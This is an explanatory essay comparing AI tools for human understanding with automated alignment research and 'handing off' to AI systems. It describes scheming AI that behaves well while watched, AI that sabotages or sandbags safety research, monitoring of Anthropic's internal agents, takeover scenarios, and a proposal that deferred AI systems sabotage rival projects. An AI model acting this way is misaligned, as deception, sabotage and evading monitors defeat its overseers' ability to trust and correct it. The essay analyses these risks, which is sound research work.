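# AI tools for human understanding during the transition to advanced AI

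## The transition and the tools proposed for it

AI for epistemics refers to AI systems and tools that help people find out what is true and make good decisions. Some people who worry about advanced AI want such tools to help researchers, officials and the public keep up with events during the transition, the period in which AI goes from assisting human experts to outperforming them at most intellectual work. The tools would explain research, teach people quickly, support work on strategy and philosophy, and help groups reason together. Others with the same worry would rather have capable AI systems work directly on making their successors safe. A third group doubts that people could check either kind of help in time, and wants AI development to slow down.

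All three camps are responding to the problem of alignment, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Good scores do not show what the model will do in situations that training never covered. A model that has learned to produce whatever its graders rate highly can give the same results on every test so far as one that has learned the intended goal.

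The worst version of this is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. It behaves well as long as it expects correction, then acts on its own aim once it expects to get away with it. This possibility makes much of the ordinary evidence for trustworthiness unreliable, since a trustworthy system and a patient schemer would both have a clean record.

Automated alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue intended goals, done mostly by AI systems. These systems would propose training methods, run experiments, look for hidden aims inside other models and write up their findings. OpenAI expects this to come with automated research in general, writing in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Somebody still has to judge the results, because if the system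 doing the research might itself be scheming, its findings about how to detect scheming shouldn't be taken on trust.

The usual answer to that difficulty is scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. One method splits the work up, so that a reviewer who cannot assess a long program checks one function at a time while a second AI system points out likely errors. Another has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the assumption that a person can recognise a flaw more easily than find it. Both methods rely on many small judgements that a person can make adding up to a sound overall judgement, which may not happen when the flaw lies in how the parts fit together.

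### Why the timing matters

Many of these plans depend on a middle period of the transition, when AI systems can save an expert weeks of work, still make many of their mistakes in ways the expert can catch, and would have trouble doing serious damage unnoticed. Weaker systems are fairly safe to use but save an expert little time. Systems far beyond human experts could do an enormous amount, but people would struggle to tell good work from subtly bad work, or an honest system from a scheming one. Some plans also use each generation of AI to help make the next one trustworthy. How much anyone can get done in the middle period depends on how long it lasts, which depends partly on how fast AI speeds up its own development.

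In late 2026 that speed-up is already large, though people still direct most of the work. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times is also plausible. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's view that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (AI models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

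These numbers need some care. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score, so it says little about whether AI is getting better at explaining a confusing result or thinking through a strategy. OpenAI's agents managed 79% of the jobs that consisted of monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. The company also warned, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports, that some of the gain may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Anthropic's own index has Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, which means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It has Claude working with full autonomy in none of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in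 building AI surging?*

People also still supply most of the ideas, at least at OpenAI. Its pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of them said they worked out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the company's coding assistant, and one told the company he had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez explains that the trend worries people because, if each model helps build the next one sooner, there is less time in each generation to verify that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor.

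Very little of the effort goes to safety so far. According to Mint, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one sample week of July. In the work that AI was driving, the share was about 12%. Model development could therefore double in pace without alignment research doing the same. Both figures come from a single week, so they don't show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

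### Four families of tool

There is no standard way to classify the tools. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition, sorts them into three clusters: tools for knowing, tools for coordinating, and tools aimed at a specific risk. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026) uses five headings, including "strategic awareness" and personal assistants that help people act on their own long-term values. Forethought's third cluster includes automated alignment research, so even an organisation that promotes tools for human understanding does not treat them as competing with that research. Four families of tools matter most for keeping people informed and capable.

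**Research synthesis and explanation.** These tools gather findings, compare them and present them in a form a busy reader can use. The most demanding version is research distillation, which turns a body of research into a shorter, clearer account that a reader can understand and check. Forethought suggests a system that traces the implications of each new piece of information through a database of existing knowledge and flags what might need rethinking. For example, if a new experiment showed that a popular test for scheming misses an important class of cases, the tool would point a safety team to the parts of its plan that rely on that test.

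**Tutoring.** An AI tutor tries to improve what a learner can do, whereas even an excellent explanation can leave the reader no better at handling the next problem. For example, an official might have six weeks before she must judge an AI company's safety case. A tutor could give her problems drawn from old cases, find that she confuses "the test found no scheming" with "the model does not scheme", and return to the point until she stops making the mistake. The tutor should be judged by how well she then performs without it.

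**Help with strategy and philosophy.** These tools work on questions whose answers can't be checked quickly. A government might ask a forecasting system how likely a frontier model is to be stolen in the next year under each of three security policies, and then ask which assumptions explain the difference. Forethought also wants AI help with moral reflection and hard philosophical questions, on the grounds that a subtle moral error could be catastrophic. Unlike a forecast, an argument about what people owe to future generations can never be checked against events.

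**Tools for collective reasoning** help groups work out what they agree on, what they dispute and what they could do together. They include fact-checking systems and negotiation tools. For example, two AI companies might each be willing to slow down if the other did, but neither wants to reveal how far it would go. Each could give its limits in confidence to a negotiation tool, which would search many possible agreements for one that both would accept. Forethought notes that coordination tools can also do harm, for instance by helping a small clique gain and keep power.

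### An answer, an understanding, and the power to act

The phrase "keeping humans in charge" could easily describe any of these tools, but it combines three things that don't always occur together: having an answer, understanding why it is right, and having the power to act on it.

Suppose a company director must decide whether to train a larger model, and an AI system tells her that a new training method has removed the risk of scheming. If that is true, she has a correct answer. She understands it only if she can say what the evidence is, what observation would count against it, and whether the method would still work on a model unlike those in the experiments. She has the power to act on it only if she can stop the training run even when investors object and competitors are close behind. A research summary might give her the correct answer, and a good tutor might help her understand it.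 Better explanations do not give her the power to stop the run, which depends on her company, its owners and the law.

METR's report on Anthropic is a real case of the same split. Anyone can read its answer, roughly a doubling, but outside readers can't work out whether the evidence supports it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but defended them partly because the details could help other developers go faster. METR's researchers saw far more than the public and understand the matter better, but this gave them no authority over Anthropic's next training run, and they too found that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

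### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Handoff, which some authors call "deference", means that humans give AI systems work or decisions they can no longer easily check or take back. The term covers two things, and people who don't say which they mean tend to misunderstand each other.

Trust handoff means relying on AI systems that could do serious harm if they turned out to be untrustworthy, whether or not they actually cause any harm. Decision handoff means letting AI systems make the decisions, including cases where a person formally signs off but in practice approves whatever the system recommends.

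Trust handoff and decision handoff can both happen on a small scale. A programmer hands off some trust when she lets an AI model write code that she could not check for planted security flaws. If she also stops choosing how the program is organised and accepts each suggestion at a glance, she hands off decisions too. At the largest scale, trust handoff means that some set of AI systems could plausibly take over the world if they tried, and decision handoff means that AI systems in effect steer the course of society.

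Either can happen without the other. An office could let a simple AI system decide every meeting time with almost no risk. Conversely, people could make every important choice at an AI company while its agents have enough access to the company's computers to sabotage its research. People may also have good reason not to leave a decision to a trustworthy AI. A town council could be right not to let a planner who never lies and always obeys choose where the houses go, if he cares about different things than the residents do.

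Anthropic's own operations show how hard it can be to say where trust handoff begins. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, Mint reports. An automated monitor checked every action before execution. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. Whether this already counts as trust handoff depends on how much damage the agents could do if they tried and whether the monitors would stop them, neither of which can be determined from the number of transcripts people read.

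There is no agreed line for when trust handoff has happened, so a prediction that it will happen in a given year is hard to prove wrong. A company's employees, for example, could wreck it if they all chose to at once, but few people would say the shareholders have handed it over, because laws, wages and mutual suspicion make such a plot unlikely. It may often be more useful to ask how much checking remains, and whether power sits with one AI system or with several that can check each other. The distinction between trust handoff and decision handoff is still useful, because "a human will always make the final decision" addresses worries about decision handoff but not about trust handoff.

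A president who makes every decision herself, but makes it from briefings that an AI system wrote, has kept the power to act. If she has no other way of knowing what is going on, she may have handed off more than she realises. This borderline case matters a great deal for tools of understanding.

### Three views, and where they part

On the first view, the priority is to build and spread tools for understanding while AI systems are still near human level, so that people make the later choices well. On the second, it is to automate alignment research, using AI systems to solve alignment faster than people could, and then to rely on the systems that result. On the third, it is to slow AI development, because nobody can check either the tools or the automated research in time.

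The argument over handoff intensified in November 2026, under the label "handoverism". Critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand the future to AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the company has no plan for this. He opposes a handover, and in *AI #197* he argues that people who say they do not intend one must still explain what they would do instead, even with an aligned superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability).

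Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help answer. Are AI-written explanations of research accurate enough to rely on? Does AI tutoring leave people with lasting skills? Can people read and check research as fast as AI systems produce it, and can they tell good alignment research from bad when an AI system did the work? Strategy and philosophy often lack ground truth (an independent way to tell whether an answer was right), so it is unclear how anyone would find out that a tool was helping.

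Other questions, which concern institutions more than individuals, are whether groups that reason with AI tools make better decisions and whether leaders who depend on AI advice can still notice when it is wrong. The three views also differ on whether keeping humans informed and in charge could replace automated alignment work or is needed for that work to be safe.

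## The case for equipping people first

The first view starts from the claim that hardly anyone with the power to prevent an AI catastrophe wants one. If one happens, the most likely reason is therefore that somebody important misjudged the danger, and tools that helped such people judge better would remove a large part of the risk. Lukas Finnveden made this argument in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Forethought repeated it in 2026, hoping that better information and understanding would help key decision-makers avoid "catastrophic unforced errors".

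### Unforced errors

Finnveden argues that the vast majority of powerful people do not want AI systems to take over, and that many of them underestimate the chance that it will happen. He concludes that most of the risk comes from "unforced errors", choices that people would not make if they saw the odds clearly. An executive makes such an error if she releases a dangerous system because she thinks it is safe, but not if she wants the system to rule the world.

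He roughly estimates that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he thought people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. (A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) He reasons the same way about human extinction from any cause, and strongly suspects that the many people who oppose it could stop the few who might try to bring it about.

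The number is one person's estimate for a world in which people already judge the risk well. It doesn't show how much AI tools would help bring that about. Suppose someone puts the chance of takeover at 20% overall, and at 10% if the key people judge the risk well. Tools that raised the chance of good judgement by ten percentage points would then cut the overall risk by about one point. That would be a remarkable achievement for a small field, but far less than halving the risk.

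The number also depends on people acting on what they know. Finnveden thinks some risk would remain from races in which each side believes losing to its rival would be about as bad as a takeover. He expects a government that took the danger seriously to stop a race among its own companies. He is less sure about races between countries, though "decently optimistic" if everyone involved put the risk at 20% or more. A company director who understands the danger but can't stop the training run is not making an unforced error. If most of the dangerous decisions fall to people in her position, better beliefs will help much less than Finnveden hopes.

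Finnveden's *Project ideas*, an earlier list of things people might work on, describes two situations in which it could be useful to ask an AI system whether AI systems are dangerous, odd as that may seem. In the first, developers have aligned their current systems but worry about more capable ones, and the current system could advise them on its successor. In the second, people trust an AI system on questions where they can spot-check its answers, but still fear that it will one day turn on them. The second situation is less reassuring, because a scheming system would pass the spot checks too.

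### Why early habits might last

These arguments call for action today only if people can't simply switch to good tools when they appear. Finnveden gives several reasons to think that what happens early will persist, though he considers them less solid than his argument that the subject is important.

His model for a trusted adviser is the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s to give Congress non-partisan estimates. He would like to see a similar agency use AI to advise on policy. Such an agency would need years to build a reputation. If it opened only when a crisis arrived, nobody would have a record of its past answers to judge it by.

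People may also find it easier to agree on a method before they know what it will conclude. Nobody yet knows which side an AI system trained for accuracy would favour in a bitter dispute over immigration, for example. Both sides think they are right, so both have some reason to endorse the method. Once the system gives answers, the side that dislikes them has a reason to call the method faulty.

Bad judgement can also sustain itself. Finnveden thinks people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough, but people who can't tell a reliable method from an unreliable one will keep choosing badly. *AI for epistemics* similarly says that such feedback loops could leave people much better informed than they have ever been, or much worse. This persistence is a reason to act early only if the early tools are good. A mediocre tool could also keep its users' trust just by being first, a danger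 Forethought calls trust lock-in.

### Shulman's pandemic adviser

Finnveden credits many of his ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman, who gave his own account of them in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Shulman is confident that excellent AI advice will exist eventually, just as he is confident that an advanced civilisation would discover germs. But he worries about how good the advice will be when people face the first big decisions about AI, and about how they could know whether to trust it. For example, if an official asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends rules that suit OpenAI, the official has good reason to be suspicious.

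Shulman uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show what trusted AI advice could do. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. An AI adviser would have told them what served the country as a whole, and following its advice would have protected them from blame if things went wrong. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control botched its own test while preventing others from testing. A president with an AI adviser he trusted could have seen how the delay would hurt him at the next election and overruled the agency. Shulman also thinks governments spent far too little on making vaccines early, partly because no politician wanted to be blamed for funding one that failed. If everybody had known what the best available advice was, politicians would have had more to fear from ignoring it.

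The adviser in Finnveden's story gives officials information they lack and changes who gets the blame. The second effect might well matter more, since plenty of people knew in early 2020 that testing was important. But it only works if the public already regards the adviser as honest and competent, which requires the kind of track record Finnveden wants people to start building now.

Shulman tells this story with hindsight, knowing which advice was right. He would reply that some experts said at the time that vaccines could come much faster than usual, so the answer could be found, but politicians had no easy way to tell those experts from the more cautious ones. That is a fair reply for vaccines, but it is less clear that anyone today knows how to handle AI systems smarter than people.

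Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised the objections a political scientist might make: some things are unknowable without experiments, people distrust even sources with excellent records, and politics is about power as much as knowledge. Shulman answered that some people already forecast better than others, so forecasting is a skill that can be improved. He added that leaders could have their own allies build or audit an AI adviser without first convincing the public, and that even 5% of voters could decide elections if they took such advice seriously.

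He also suggests a way to get opponents to trust the same answers. Left-wing and right-wing computer scientists could each train a model purely to predict events, then examine what it has learned. If the two models agreed, a non-technical bystander would have some reason to believe them, much as it reassures people that geologists of every religion give the same age for the dinosaurs. This would work well once many groups can train strong models. Shulman concedes that the really hard cases come earlier, when one company or country is far ahead and its rivals can't inspect the system it offers them. The first view depends most on people trusting the advice during that same period.

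### Changing the order in which capabilities arrive

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make a more modest claim that doesn't depend on habits lasting. They accept that anyone is unlikely to bring a useful AI tool forward by decades. The most profitable tools might arrive a few weeks or months sooner, and neglected ones many months or even years sooner. They think this could be enough, because when AI is improving quickly, a few months can determine whether the protection against a danger arrives before the danger does.

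Suppose AI makes it practical for a small group to design a pandemic virus in March 2028, and a screening system that could catch the group's DNA order is due that July. Finishing the system five months sooner would put it in place before the danger. The same speedup would achieve very little if the system was going to be early anyway, or three years late.

There is some reason to expect the order to be wrong by default. Finnveden contrasts building technology with understanding the world, which for him includes forecasting, policy and philosophy. A program either runs or crashes, and engineers can often describe their problem with precise mathematics. Someone advising on a treaty has to combine messy evidence from several fields and correct for political bias, and may wait years to learn whether the advice was good. Current AI training works best where feedback is plentiful, so he finds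 it plausible that AI systems will learn to make frightening things before they learn to advise on them. He admits that each contrast has exceptions. We can't tell from METR's estimate for Anthropic whether he is right, because nobody has measured progress in policy advice in a comparable way.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to hurry a particular tool along.

One way to advance these tools is to improve the data and tests used to develop them. A group that wants AI to warn people about bad decisions could collect a large set of known mistakes for it to learn from. Researchers who want help with their own field could save their working notes and discussions, which show how they reached their results. Good tests help because developers can train against them and compete to do well on them.

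Another option is to improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and breaks a task into steps. The next model may make this work obsolete within months. It could still be worth doing if an important decision will be made in those months, or if the better tool produces data that its successors can use.

The third lever is computing power. As AI takes over more research, whoever allocates the computers increasingly decides which research gets done. Such decisions gave safety work its small share of computing power at Anthropic in July. Persuading a few executives or officials to choose differently might achieve more than building any single tool.

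The last is to remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI. A ministry may refuse a good forecasting tool because the interface is confusing, or because it can't send confidential documents to an outside company. Somebody could fix the interface or build the privacy protection before the model is ready.

Anyone can start on most of this work without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires wide agreement. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that speeding up helpful tools makes fewer enemies, and that if one investor abandons a risky product, another may step in. These are good reasons for a small group to choose this work, but they don't show that it would be enough. A well-informed government might still conclude that it should slow AI down.

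This work risks speeding up AI in general. Forethought thinks the risk hardly applies to something like a negotiation tool, which is peripheral to AI progress. It thinks the risk could matter for tools that automate research, because methods that work in one field may spread to others. For those tools, it would weigh the benefit of having them sooner against the harm of having less time before advanced AI arrives. Finnveden suspects that developers can reach dangerous systems by fairly simple scaling, so he doesn't expect better reasoning tools to make those systems arrive much sooner. He still recommends working on forecasting rather than coding.

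On this basis, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should focus on accelerating such tools now, and that more than half might reasonably do so later. Their reasons are that the area is under-explored, that people can work on it in parallel, and that it may let them direct AI labour far exceeding their own. They don't show how they arrived at 30%. More importantly, the figure covers every tool on their list, including automated alignment research and better computer security, so someone could accept it and still assign everyone to the second view's projects.

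### Would the tools come anyway?

Many people think the market is a sufficient answer to all this. AI companies already have good reason to make their products accurate, and each new model does many things that earlier models needed special software to do. Shulman accepts much of this argument. An AI system that writes programs has to predict whether they will crash, so he sees the ability to work out what is true as closely connected to being useful. Traders will also pay well for good economic forecasts.

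Forethought's appendices describe how an effort to speed up a tool could make no difference. Companies may have already taken the best opportunities, or a charity's project may displace one that a company would otherwise have funded. AI may later make the work trivial to reproduce. The underlying technology can also change, as happened to older machine-translation systems when deep learning arrived. Forethought replies that a temporary gain is enough if it arrives at a crucial time or lasts reasonably long, and that people can choose work that companies have little reason to do.

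In Finnveden's version of this advice, people should avoid problems that more computing power will solve by default, because methods that exploit computing power tend to overtake methods that build in human expertise. They should also avoid problems that industry already has strong reasons to solve, such as making AI agents better at long tasks.

His favourite proposals do not all pass these tests equally well. He proposed having AI systems write forecasting questions about tomorrow's news, answer them, and grade the answers once the news is out. This uses computing power rather than human expertise, so it passes the first test. But by April 2026 Forethought thought that investors were probably already interested in forecasting, which makes the second test harder to pass.

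He also wanted experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth on questions they can't easily check, and which kinds mislead them. These experiments look like a stronger candidate. Faster computers don't replace the human subjects, and companies can more easily measure whether a user was persuaded than whether she was persuaded of something true. The experiments are also hard to do later. A researcher can train a model only on text from before 2023 and repeatedly ask it to forecast 2024, but human subjects already know what happened that year.

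The market objection became harder to dismiss as AI began to do more of the development work. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April 2026, largely accepts that building the tools will stop being the difficult part. Two years earlier, it says, the main obstacle was weak models. By 2026 the models were good enough for many useful tools, but too few people were putting serious effort into developing them. As AI takes over that work, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly.

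Forethought expects the difficulty to shift to computing power, adoption and testing. Computing power becomes scarce, which favours large companies and governments. People have to adopt the tools and trust the right ones. Developers need ground truth to test the tools' answers against. They can check forecasts against events, but people are poor at telling a philosophical clarification that really helps from one that merely satisfies them. Developers could ask human experts to judge, but the experts' time becomes relatively more expensive as machines do everything else. Without good judgements to test against, a tool might steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing.

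Cheap development can even make matters worse. Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of the editorial judgement and subject knowledge that building a good tool for tracking misinformation used to take. If building one mainly takes computing power, a propagandist can do it just as easily.

This changes what people should do under the first view. Building another research assistant looks less valuable than it did in 2024. Recording how good researchers argue looks more valuable, because those discussions happen at human speed and nobody can recreate them afterwards. Forethought also suggests that groups with good incentives but little money should test and audit the tools that richer organisations build. Shulman reached a similar conclusion in 2024, arguing that a small outside group can't match an AI company's resources but has an independence the company lacks.

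### What people have built

The efforts so far are small. When Finnveden wrote in 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus was running a series of contests for AI forecasters only, and the funder Open Philanthropy had paid the company FutureSearch to develop forecasting tests. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* covered the wider field. It paid fellows between $25,000 and $50,000 to spend twelve weeks from mid-July 2025 on pilot projects in AI for epistemics and coordination. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Oly Sourbut, a researcher at the Foundation, has discussed the kinds of tool it has in mind, from collective fact-checking to scenario planning.

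Someone speaking for the organisers commented on a Forethought newsletter that some of the projects were continuing after the fellowship, several with the Foundation's support, and that the organisers had not decided whether to run more fellowships. Continued funding shows that somebody still believes in the projects, but it would be much stronger evidence of their usefulness if an official had changed a decision because of one, or if a research team relied on one. A stipend also pays only for a person's time, while Forethought now expects the best tools to need large computing budgets.

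In April 2026 Forethought was "pretty confident" that people could already build a number of highly useful tools that nobody had yet built. This counts against the idea that the market supplies such tools promptly, but it could also mean that few people want them. A commenter on *AI for epistemics* suggested that most of the task may be getting people to try to understand things accurately. If so, better models and more computing power would not remove the main obstacle.

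## The case for automating alignment research and handing over

Well-informed leaders would still need someone to solve the alignment problem. People who hold the second view doubt that human researchers can do it in time, however good their tools are.

### Why human researchers may be too slow

Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that learning to build a superintelligence safely might take an enormous amount of research, and that developers may need the results soon, as AI speeds up its own development. If safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few, he thinks researchers probably won't have enough time.

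The field is small. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers working on catastrophic AI risks in 2018 and about 600 by 2025. Training another thousand researchers would take years, but a company with enough computers can start another thousand copies of a model in an afternoon.

Time may be short. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it begins to automate AI research, and concludes that developers should probably slow down now. Carlsmith also wants restraint, but worries that a long global pause will be hard to achieve. If the pause is short, he thinks a great deal depends on whether AI can safely do alignment research in the time available. The case for automation therefore depends partly on a political judgement,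 and someone who thought governments could agree on a ten-year pause would have less reason to accept it.

### The alignment MVP

A minimum viable product, or MVP, is the simplest version of a product that does the job. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to alignment in 2022. In Carlsmith's version, an alignment MVP is AI labour that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. It needn't be superintelligent, and people can build it before they know how to make a superintelligence safe.

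Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is a better target than an aligned superintelligence. If people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP, which is no harder, and use it to speed up the rest of the work. If they couldn't, they might still manage to build the MVP and finish with its help. AI companies already think this way about capabilities, since they expect to automate their own research step by step rather than design a superintelligence themselves.

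This argument shows that the MVP route works whenever the humans-only route would, but not that either works. The comparison with capabilities may also be too hopeful. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that developers can judge capabilities by measures as simple as revenue, and can try again when an attempt fails. With alignment, people have to rely on their own judgment, which may be wrong, and might not survive a failure. Capabilities research could therefore be easier to automate than alignment research, no matter how hard anyone works on the latter. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible.

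He does expect a period in which AI systems could do the job. A system able to escape human control could probably also do expert alignment research, and it would eventually need to in order to build successors that shared its aims. The difficulty is getting the system to do this work for people. A schemer might sabotage its research or pretend to be bad at it. An honest system might do poorly because alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Even a company with an alignment MVP could fail by giving it too little time or computing power.

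People can have an alignment MVP without having handed off. Carlsmith uses "handoff" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the automated research safe and good. Before then, AI systems could run a project from start to finish while people read the results and stepped in only when something looked wrong. This assumes that people would notice problems, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) disputes even for systems that are not scheming.

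### Which work AI can take over first

AI is ready for some kinds of alignment research much sooner than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, November 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work.

AI systems can already do some empirical research, which means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, and used the scores to look for a better method.

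The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the team had held back and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, although those researchers had only up to eight hours each, which is not long for research. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The automated researchers had a score showing whether each attempt had worked, so the experiment is good evidence about failures that somebody already knows how to measure.

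Conceptual research covers what alignment should mean, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt includes the design of good tests, though in practice the same researchers often design the tests and run the experiments. Conceptual work is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress to train on. He thinks people would be "approximately done" if AI systems could do it well, since those systems could prepare the automation of everything else.

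Direct alignment work is the engineering side, which makes a particular system more aligned. For example, an AI system might audit another model's training data or supervise that model during training. At the extreme, a system that already cared about being aligned would consider each change to itself and accept only those that made it more aligned. Cotton-Barratt likens this to meditation rather than brain surgery on oneself. The risk is that people might wrongly believe the system cared enough at the start.

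He sees little reason to hurry the automation of experiments, because it needs nearly the same skills that AI companies are already building for their own research. He would rather people worked out what the experiments should measure. Without a good measure, a company could run a million experiments to raise a model's alignment score and end up with a less aligned model than if it had followed its best judgement.

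Carlsmith is more hopeful about what experiments can achieve. He thinks automated empirical research could test ways of checking AI work, and so help automate conceptual research. This requires a test that separates good conceptual work from bad, and designing one is itself a conceptual problem in Cotton-Barratt's scheme. Cotton-Barratt sees the main purpose of experiments and direct work as avoiding a catastrophe for long enough to automate the conceptual research.

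### Passing the buck

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the next step "passing the buck" to AI. It requires AI systems that are as capable as human experts at the safety work, and good reason for people to trust them with it. A developer who checked only their capability might be relying on systems that skillfully sabotage the work.

Under this plan, people only have to make the first generation trustworthy, so they never have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Clymer illustrates this with an AI system that faithfully does whatever a particular expert would do in three months. That system creates one that can do six months of the expert's work, which creates one that can do a year's, and so on up to decades. Each system takes on work only a little longer than its predecessor's, so the main danger is a successor that schemes, and Clymer thinks preventing this is most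 of the problem people need to solve. He doubts that anyone would build the chain in quite this way.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI risk nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a much fuller account in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* In what he calls full deference, AI systems do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects and bioweapons, and make the strategic decisions. This would be trust handoff on the largest scale and would also involve a good deal of decision handoff.

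He would hand off to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research and strategy, and probably no smarter than top human experts. He expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Waiting for smarter ones would save little time, because expert-level AI might already work more than 30 times faster than people. The slow part is the preparation, while people are trying to make the first systems fit for the job. Suppose that takes four months, and the AI systems then do work that would take people 20 months. The whole effort would last five months if the systems worked at 20 times human speed, and just over four months at 500 times.

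Greenblatt also worries that developers will put off preparing for handoff because it sounds frightening, while they keep building stronger systems. He would welcome a slowdown that gave people longer to prepare. But if capabilities keep advancing while nobody prepares, developers will eventually hand over to more dangerous systems.

Any system capable enough for this plan may be more capable than the plan allows. Strategy and philosophy offer little data, so a system might need to learn from scarce evidence as efficiently as the best human experts. Such a system could very quickly become superhuman at most things if a company trained it on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime. Greenblatt guesses that handoff doesn't require this kind of learning, but he isn't confident, and he says the doubt makes the proposal less attractive.

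### Judgement without feedback

Besides being skilled at research, the systems would need to be wise, which for Greenblatt includes forming accurate beliefs even where feedback is poor or absent. They would have to foresee safety problems that nobody has encountered, decide when to build a stronger successor and when to wait, and handle the philosophical questions that bear on those choices. They would also have to keep their judgement sound and avoid talking one another into delusions, perhaps while hundreds of thousands of copies run at 50 times human speed for months.

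Greenblatt thinks judgement like that of today's AI safety experts would probably be good enough for the task, even though their wide disagreement about what to do might suggest otherwise. He names four well-known people who disagree enormously, including Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Mistakes within their range of views might make the work several times slower without ruining it. He adds that human researchers would have the same disagreements. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rather leave the research to people, but, as he acknowledges, the risk could be too high either way.

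Greenblatt would test whether a system was ready by giving it substitutes for the real work. Researchers could keep a field's results out of a model's training data and see whether it rediscovers them, or ask it to reproduce unpublished findings. Later they could give it a trial project a fifth as long as the real assignment. At 50 times human speed, the trial might amount to several years of work for many people. He expects such tests to guide improvements but not to give strong assurance, partly because people might need months or years to check the result.

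### The Basin of Good Deference

The first systems would not need to be perfect, because part of their job would be to improve their successors. Greenblatt hopes they would start in what he calls the Basin of Good Deference. AI systems in this basin are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, while avoiding catastrophe. Systems that start outside it might produce slightly worse successors, which would produce even worse ones. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he doesn't know how hard it is to get into.

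Keeping systems inside the basin takes extra research effort, which Greenblatt calls a tax. For any level of capability, the tax is this extra effort as a share of the effort needed to reach that level. If a company needs a month of research to build its next model, a tax of 100% means another month to keep the model safe to rely on, and a tax of 1,000% means ten more months. The tax could be close to zero if somebody found a method that kept working as systems improved. Greenblatt hopes it will fall over time, because he expects plentiful AI labour to help this work more than it helps capabilities research.

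How long a company can delay depends on its lead. If its closest rival is two months behind, it can delay for one month but not ten, unless its AI systems gain it more time. Greenblatt suggests that they could do this by making agreements with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them, pressing for new policies, or sharing safety methods so that other developers act more sensibly. Sabotage might provoke the conflict the company hoped to avoid.

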